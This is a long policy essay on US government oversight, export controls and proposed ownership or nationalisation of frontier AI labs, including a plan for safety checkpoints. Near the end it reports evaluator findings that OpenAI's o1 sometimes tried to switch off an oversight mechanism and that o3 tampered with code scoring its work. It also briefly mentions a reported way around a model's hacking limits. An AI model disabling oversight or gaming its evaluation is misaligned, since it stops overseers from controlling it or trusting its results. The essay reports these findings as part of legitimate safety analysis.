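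In August the leading developers accepted a framework for these reviews at a White House meeting, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, although these include the Chinese models that most worry Washington. The framework would reportedly also limit the access a developer's own staff have to a model during its review. This could be a real safeguard, because companies often use new models internally long before releasing them.

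Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some details may need to stay secret but warn that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could let those companies capture their regulator. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials have applied the same threshold to every company. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan).

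### Two disputes with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Cato Institute analysts Huddleston and DeHaven point out in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026) that the government could instead have cancelled the contract and found another supplier.

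Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the main measures against it. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in place while it considered the case. The government denied retaliating unlawfully. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks; Anthropic was not among them.

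The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But being a customer led it to demand fewer restrictions on a product whose risks the government was also supposed to assess.

In June the government complained instead that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

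The government imposed the export controls after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's limits on hacking, according to CyberScoop. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic trained new filters that it said would block the reported techniques 99.9 percent of the time. Anthropic also had CAISI stress-test the filters, CyberScoop reports. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

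Promoting AI does not always lead a government to oversee it laxly. The US government wanted American AI to win, yet it shut down a leading Anthropic model for more than two weeks. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

How the restriction ended is more troubling. One department imposed the controls, tested the repair and decided when the model could return, all without a published standard. Lutnick then wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Afterwards, Anthropic promised the government more pre-release access, according to GovCon Wire. Other developers could now see that refusing "voluntary" access might hurt them.

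### The October task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that its members include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its aims are to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. The week before, Trump had said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord, under which the companies would in effect police themselves.

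Coordination could prevent a repeat of some of the confusion in the Fable 5 dispute, when it was unclear who had the right to decide. But Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that want to use AI, and Michael's department buys it. Of the members the Associated Press named, only Ferguson heads an agency whose main job is to police companies, and that agency deals with competition and consumer protection, not catastrophic accidents.

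### Proposals to take shares

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious proposal for part-ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he proposed a tax that would make the biggest AI companies hand over half of their stock, once. These shares would carry votes, and the government would also get as many seats on each board as the other owners. A public fund would hold the shares, and its money would go first to direct payments to Americans and, as the fund grew, to needs such as health care, education and housing. Sanders argued that the public deserves a share because the companies trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations.

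Trump has spoken of a partnership in which the public would receive "pieces" of AI companies. His administration had already taken stakes in more than 20 companies in other industries. Huddleston and DeHaven object that it did so without clear authority from Congress. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, and reportedly offered the government 5 percent of its shares.

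None of these plans had given the government a stake in a leading AI developer by early December 2026. Trump and OpenAI had not announced a deal, and neither house of Congress had passed Sanders's tax. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. The tax would also face a constitutional challenge. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's stock without compensation would violate the Fifth Amendment.

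In June, several senators told *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) their views on the government owning a stake in an AI company. Angus King, an independent from Maine, said a stake would create a "built-in conflict of interest" whenever the government considered a rule that might reduce the company's profits. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, worried that other companies would expect to lose Pentagon contracts to the one the government partly owned. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opposed "big government owning Big Tech" but was more open to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

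The consumer group Public Knowledge shares King's concern about conflicts of interest, as do Huddleston and DeHaven, who think regulators might hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of the government's shares. They also fear that a president could press a company to serve political goals and justify this as protecting the public's investment.

### Whether votes and board seats would help

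Sanders says voting shares and board seats would let the government block decisions that harm the public. If the government held half of a company's board seats, it could stop any release that needed the board's approval. Its directors could also ask for test results that the company would not publish.

This power might be weaker in practice than it sounds. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 60 percent of the votes with less than 15 percent of the shares, so half of Meta's ordinary stock would not give the government half the votes. With equal representation on the board, the government could block a decision but would need at least one other director's vote to make a company spend more on safety. The government's directors would presumably answer to the president. A president who wanted new models quickly could tell them to approve a risky release. In the Pentagon's dispute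 with Anthropic, such directors could have been used to press the company to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic fought that demand in open court, but a boardroom argument would probably have stayed private.

Congress can also give a regulator the power to stop releases without the government buying shares in AI companies. The American NRC and the French ASN have used similar powers to stop reactors, and both could inspect plants and demand records. A regulator's independence can also erode, as the NRC's has since 2025, but the regulator does not start with a financial interest in the companies it regulates.

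### How much money a stake would put at risk

Suppose a new safety rule would cut the value of a $1 trillion AI company by 5 percent, or $50 billion. The government would lose $25 billion if it owned 50 percent of the company and $2.5 billion if it owned 5 percent.

But the government already has a financial interest in the company because federal corporate income tax takes 21 percent of its profits. If the company is worth $1 trillion after tax, its expected future profits before tax are worth $1 trillion ÷ 0.79, or about $1.27 trillion, and the government's share is worth about $266 billion. If the rule reduces profits by 5 percent, the government loses future tax worth about $13.3 billion.

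| Government's stake | Loss on shares | Loss of future tax | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $13.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 5 percent | $2.5 billion | $13.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 50 percent | $25 billion | $13.3 billion | $38.3 billion |

By this measure, a 5 percent stake adds less than a fifth to the government's existing interest, while a 50 percent stake nearly triples it. The tax figure is probably too high for companies that are still losing money, because they can deduct past losses from later profits. If the company paid an effective rate of 10 percent, the government would lose about $5.6 billion in tax, still more than it would lose on a 5 percent stake.

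The effect on policy depends on how officials weigh these losses. The rule costs investors and the treasury $63.3 billion in total, whoever owns the shares. Officials who counted everyone's losses equally would adopt the rule if it prevented more than $63.3 billion of harm, regardless of the size of the government's stake. If they instead counted the treasury's losses double, because those losses make their budgets harder to balance, they would want the rule to prevent about $77 billion of harm with no government stake, $79 billion with a 5 percent stake, and $102 billion with a 50 percent stake.

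King's objection is therefore much stronger against Sanders's plan than against OpenAI's reported offer. However, the calculation leaves out how much more visible a loss on shares is than a loss of tax revenue. Lost tax revenue is spread over many years, and the treasury may recover some of it from rival companies that gain customers. But a share price can fall on the day an agency proposes a rule, and the president's opponents can calculate the public's loss that evening. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that such a visible measure will draw attention away from safety.

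Regular payments to the public would add to the pressure. A loss of $25 billion is about $74 for each of 340 million Americans. Sanders cites Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut that dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. Many voters were furious, and his successor won in 2018 after promising larger payments.

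Some evidence also suggests that a government's financial interest weakens regulation less than critics expect. Carrigan found that collecting oil revenue did less harm to offshore safety regulation than most people believed. The French regulator did not relax its rules on cracked pipes to spare EDF, even though the state owned most of the company. But French law protected that regulator from the government's instructions, and no American body that tests AI has that protection.

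### The Intel stake

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an example of the state giving up most of its voting power but keeping its financial interest. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The money came from grants that Congress had already approved for chipmaking. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

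These terms limited the government's formal control but not the president's influence. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. After it, he wrote of companies that made such deals, "I love seeing their stock price go up", and promised to help them. By the end of October Intel's shares were worth roughly twice what the government had paid, a paper gain of about $8 billion. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its sales abroad and expose it to new restrictions there.

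The department that holds these shares also controls chip exports and houses the AI testing centre. So far the case is evidence that the government favours a company it partly owns, but not that it weakens safety rules, because Intel faces nothing like the risks of frontier AI. The case does show that non-voting shares would not answer King's objection, because the government would lose the same $25 billion on a 50 percent stake with or without votes. Without votes, it would also give up the power to block harmful decisions, which was Sanders's safety argument for taking the shares.

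General Motors is a closer test of safety regulation. The government took about 61 percent of the carmaker in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. In 2010 the federal road safety agency decided not to investigate airbags that failed to open in some GM cars. The cause was a faulty ignition switch, which GM's compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. But the agency had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned none of the company, so ownership is a poor explanation for the 2010 decision.

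### Arm's-length funds and golden shares

An arm's-length fund would put professional managers in charge of the shares, under rules that kept politicians out of their decisions. This would make it harder for a president to use the shares to pressure a company. But the government would still write the safety rules, and the public would still lose money when one of those rules reduced the shares' value.

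Norway's fund, which Sanders also cites, avoids most of this problem because it invests only outside Norway and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company. Norwegian regulators therefore seldom have much influence over its value. Sanders's fund could not avoid the problem this way, because it would begin with half of each of a few American companies that the US government regulates. It could gradually sell those shares and buy a wide range of others, but each sale would reduce the voting power meant to protect the public.

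The opposite approach is a golden share, which gives the state a veto without a share of the profits. The Trump administration obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the firm. It lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the administration objected. A similar share in an AI company could let the president block the release of new models. But the president would decide when to use it, and in Granite City the administration used its share to protect jobs.

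## Proposals for a government-run frontier AI laboratory

If the government bought shares in AI companies, private managers would still run the laboratories. Other proposals would have the government build frontier AI itself or direct a project to build it. Most of these proposals explain who would build the AI in more detail than who would judge its safety.

### Who would build, judge and stop

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. Investors had not done so by early December. The teams that develop models would become national laboratories overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the data centres and run them like water or electricity utilities, under strict pricing rules.

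Schneier and Sanders name no safety regulator. Their main protection is to have the public laboratories try to make AI useful instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. This change of goal could reduce the risk more than any inspector could, but a Congress worried about China could reverse it in one budget.

Portside's *There's Only One Way To Control AI* reprints a 2023 essay by Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, who wants a "Humane AI Commission", based on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to control the most advanced models. Tanglao (2024), in *To Whom Does the World Belong*, reposts an account of the comparison that calls the government "owner, not operator", because it controlled the core of the technology while contractors did most of the work. Jennings wants AI experts to run the commission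 and keep it as free of politics as possible, but he proposes no outside check on their decisions. He also doubts that Congress could write good safety rules, since even the engineers who build AI do not know exactly how it works, but his commission would have the same difficulty.

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a terrible model for safety. He prefers lightly regulated private companies. But he credits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with correcting the AEC's course, and that commission regulated heavily.

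In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most openly competitive proposal. MeriTalk reports that the commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategies, according to *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024). The recommendation did not assign anyone to judge safety. A journalist's critique, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, calls the evidence for such a race "threadbare".

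Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor comparison because private companies already have the money and expertise. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, he proposes using the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories to support the companies. He writes that some 14,000 federal officials supervise the department's more than 95,000 contractors, at least in theory. He also wants a comprehensive AI law to promote the technology's benefits while curbing its dangers, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which gave the AEC its dual mandate.

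*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and leading companies, and ranks it as safer than a private or purely American project. The partners would have to share evidence about risks before large decisions, and a clear lead over China would reduce the pressure to rush. The US government would probably still make the final decisions, and an ally that disagreed could only complain or withdraw. Withdrawal would be a real threat from the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chip-making machines, or Taiwan, whose companies make essential chips, but it would not stop a model already in training.

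Leicht's *The Moonshot* sketches a project for middle-sized powers without the United States. Reed (2026) puts its cost at about $500 billion over four years and reports that Leicht thinks it probably won't happen.

| Proposal | Who builds | Who judges safety | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Public laboratories | The laboratories, overseen by Congress | Congress |
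| Jennings | Probably contractors | The commission | The commission |
| Congressional advisers, 2024 | Mostly companies under contract | Not specified | Whoever controls the contracts and funding |
| Belfield | Companies and allied governments | The US government, after consulting allies | The US government |

Belfield's wider plan adds national regulators that could approve or refuse large training runs, and an international agency to monitor them. The agency would have a dual mandate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

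### Public laboratories that already exist

Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. These laboratories are far behind the frontier. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as much.

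Spain's public supercomputing centre in Barcelona builds the ALIA family of models. The ministry that funds them also houses Spain's AI regulator, but the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so part of the oversight comes from outside the Spanish state. Switzerland and Singapore have relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidance.

Abu Dhabi comes closer to the AEC's arrangement. Its Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to a government research council. In 2024 the emirate created a second council to make AI policy and gave the head of the research council a seat on it. The policy council's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chaired G42, a leading AI company in the emirate.

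China Telecom, a state-owned company, trains its own large models. Schneier writes in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* that many people also regard nominally private companies such as Alibaba and Huawei as extensions of the state. Under rules from 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China assesses public chatbots, whoever owns them. The rules do not cover models that a developer keeps from the public, so they would not apply to a secret state project.

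### Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should build AGI, but sets out the most detailed plan for making such a project safer. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to forbid the riskiest steps. The engineers would need its approval at several checkpoints:

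- before the main training of a new model
- before the further training that refines it
- before anyone in the project uses it
- before it gets access to more data, computers or other systems

At each checkpoint, the engineers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was below a limit the board had set. The board could make minor, reversible decisions by simple majority, but passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority.

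Hastings-Woodhouse's rule puts the burden of proof on the builders, so work would stop if evidence of safety were missing. She expects it to stop, because she thinks researchers cannot yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. The AEC, by contrast, licensed large reactors before anyone had tested their emergency cooling at full scale, and critics then had to show that the cooling might fail.

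Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had no comparable right. The staff member who asked for the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the teams found the warning credible, it would go to the board and the White House within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the staff's right to halt training, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

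Staff could take less urgent disagreements to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them, and they could appeal. This procedure, copied from one at the NRC, might have helped researchers like Curtis Haire, who lost his job after testifying about the AEC's cooling research. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. Federal contractors are now protected if they report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

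One internal team would audit the project's safety methods, perhaps under a special inspector general. Another would only estimate risks, so that the people deciding whether to accept them would not also measure them. A separate office would track foreign rivals, because the builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious.

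### One limit for the whole country

Hastings-Woodhouse sees a clear advantage in a single project. AI companies have promised to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, but each sets its own limit and falls behind if it pauses alone. She notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A single project could set one limit and keep to it, because it would have no domestic rival to overtake it.

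An example with invented numbers illustrates the possible benefit of a single project. Suppose five American companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project with the same error rate. If a foreign laboratory also has an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one mistake rises to 47 percent with five American companies and 19 percent with one project.

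However, the project might frighten the foreign laboratory into taking more risks. If the foreign laboratory's chance of a mistake rose from 10 percent to 41 percent, the total would return to 47 percent, and the single project would not have reduced the risk. The same would happen if political pressure instead raised the project's own chance to 41 percent.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of losing control of AI as equally high under an American national project and under a lightly regulated private industry. They expect a national project to make it harder for terrorists and criminals to misuse AI but to make war more likely. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. But they identify the weak point in the argument for a single limit, which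 is that it binds only one country.

The project's lead over its competitors would determine how long it could pause without being overtaken. Schneier and Sanders say open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind the leading American laboratories. If the project's lead were that short, a Chinese laboratory could overtake it during a six-month pause. Pooling the country's computing power might lengthen the lead, and Chinese laboratories might slow down if they had less American work to learn from.

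Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of being overtaken could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive. To prepare for this, she proposes developing ways to verify an international agreement. If the project paused, she would want the United States to tell China, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty. Otherwise the pause would depend on whether the board could resist a president who thought the country was losing.

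### A board inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointment process for her proposed board on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president would nominate up to five members, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to one party. Unlike the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, her proposed board could refuse permission as well as give advice.

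If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, the three members from the president's party could not pass a checkpoint alone. But the law would have to require four votes however many seats were filled, or a president could leave the other two seats empty and get unanimous approval from three allies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has lost much of its power since 2025 because of vacancies. Under a fixed four-vote rule, two vacancies on Hastings-Woodhouse's board would instead stop the project. This would give the president a reason to fill them, though perhaps with people chosen to vote yes. Members would also need protection from dismissal, and President Trump's removal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 suggests that such protection can fail.

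Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board among the project's leaders, so it would not be fully separate from the organisation it judged. But unlike the AEC's commissioners, its members would have no duty to promote the technology. In this respect the board would be more like the technical authority in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which can require a repair without being responsible for the delay.

Finding independent board members could be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the government's AI testing centre and from research groups such as METR, which tests AI models. The project might already have hired many of the companies' researchers. If it then recruited the best outside critics for its board, few people would be left who knew enough to criticise the board.

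### What oversight a takeover could remove

California's SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model and regularly send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days and may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the publishing and reporting rules.

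A federal laboratory would probably escape nearly all of this. The law applies to a "person" who trains a very large model, and it does not specify whether a government counts as one. Even if it does, states cannot regulate federal agencies unless Congress clearly consents, which is why Ohio lost its case over fines at a uranium plant. The strictest duties and the fines apply only to developers with gross revenues above $500 million a year, and a laboratory funded by Congress might have almost no revenue. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

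A company that ran the laboratory under contract, as companies did at the AEC's weapons plants, could still count as a "person" with large revenues under SB 53. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the government could write the contract to override the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is stricter in some ways, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, but it excludes governments more clearly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Assembly's version of the final text, defines a "person" with a list of private bodies that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The law also exempts a public AI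 project, Empire AI, a university computing consortium that the state helps to fund but that is not at the frontier.

The European Union's AI Act expressly covers state developers. Its definition of a provider, the party responsible for a model, includes a "public authority, agency or other body". A state laboratory that offered a general-purpose model in Europe would have to document it and, if the model was powerful enough, assess and reduce its most serious risks. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American model that the government kept for its own use would never enter the European market.

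Congress could close the American gap in the law that created the laboratory. It would have to impose similar duties and waive sovereign immunity.

### Outside evaluators and classified work

Some private developers already let outsiders test their models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR to evaluate their most advanced systems. Another research group, Apollo Research, has tested OpenAI's models for signs of deception.

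Both groups have published unwelcome findings. In December 2024 Apollo reported that, in tests, OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to switch off an oversight mechanism that conflicted with its assigned goal. In 2025 METR reported that a later OpenAI model, o3, sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the code that scored its work.

Private companies can keep secrets too, since they decide what evaluators may see. But an evaluator that finds a company's terms too restrictive can refuse the work and say so in public.

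In a classified government laboratory, evaluators would need security clearances, and officials would review their reports before publication. Disclosing classified findings without permission can be a crime. The agency that a report criticised might also decide which parts of it to classify.

Evaluators could still publish some of their findings if the laboratory's work were classified. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Department must send its inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and then publish them, except for material that would threaten national security. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also publishes criticism of secret weapons plants. The inspector general and the board have rights that Congress wrote into law, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on agreements with the companies, which a new government owner might end. The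 laboratory's founding law could preserve the evaluators' role by guaranteeing them access and a public summary, and by letting someone outside the laboratory settle disputes over what to withhold.

### The case against any state control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects every form of state control. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. Under state control, he argues, officials would choose which companies and methods to support, and companies would compete for political favour. He expects this to weaken the United States against China and to threaten free speech.

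Part of this argument is that a state monopoly would lose a safety check, because rival laboratories can find faults in one another's models and try different safety methods. Thierer also warns that a government that decided which answers were unsafe could use that power to suppress opinions it disliked. He cites threats by Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Those broadcasters were private, so private ownership does not remove the danger, but the head of a state laboratory could change a model's answers without threatening anyone.

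Thierer's complaint that state control would bring slow reviews and licensing applies equally to Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints. How much the complaint matters depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, and Thierer says little about catastrophic accidents.

One of Thierer's main examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The industry captured the board, and Congress later abolished it. Congress left airline safety with another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and flying continued to get safer. The example supports ending the government's economic control of an industry while keeping a strong safety regulator. Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations" as an alternative to state ownership but objects to licensing, even though the FAA must certify every new airliner design before it can carry passengers.
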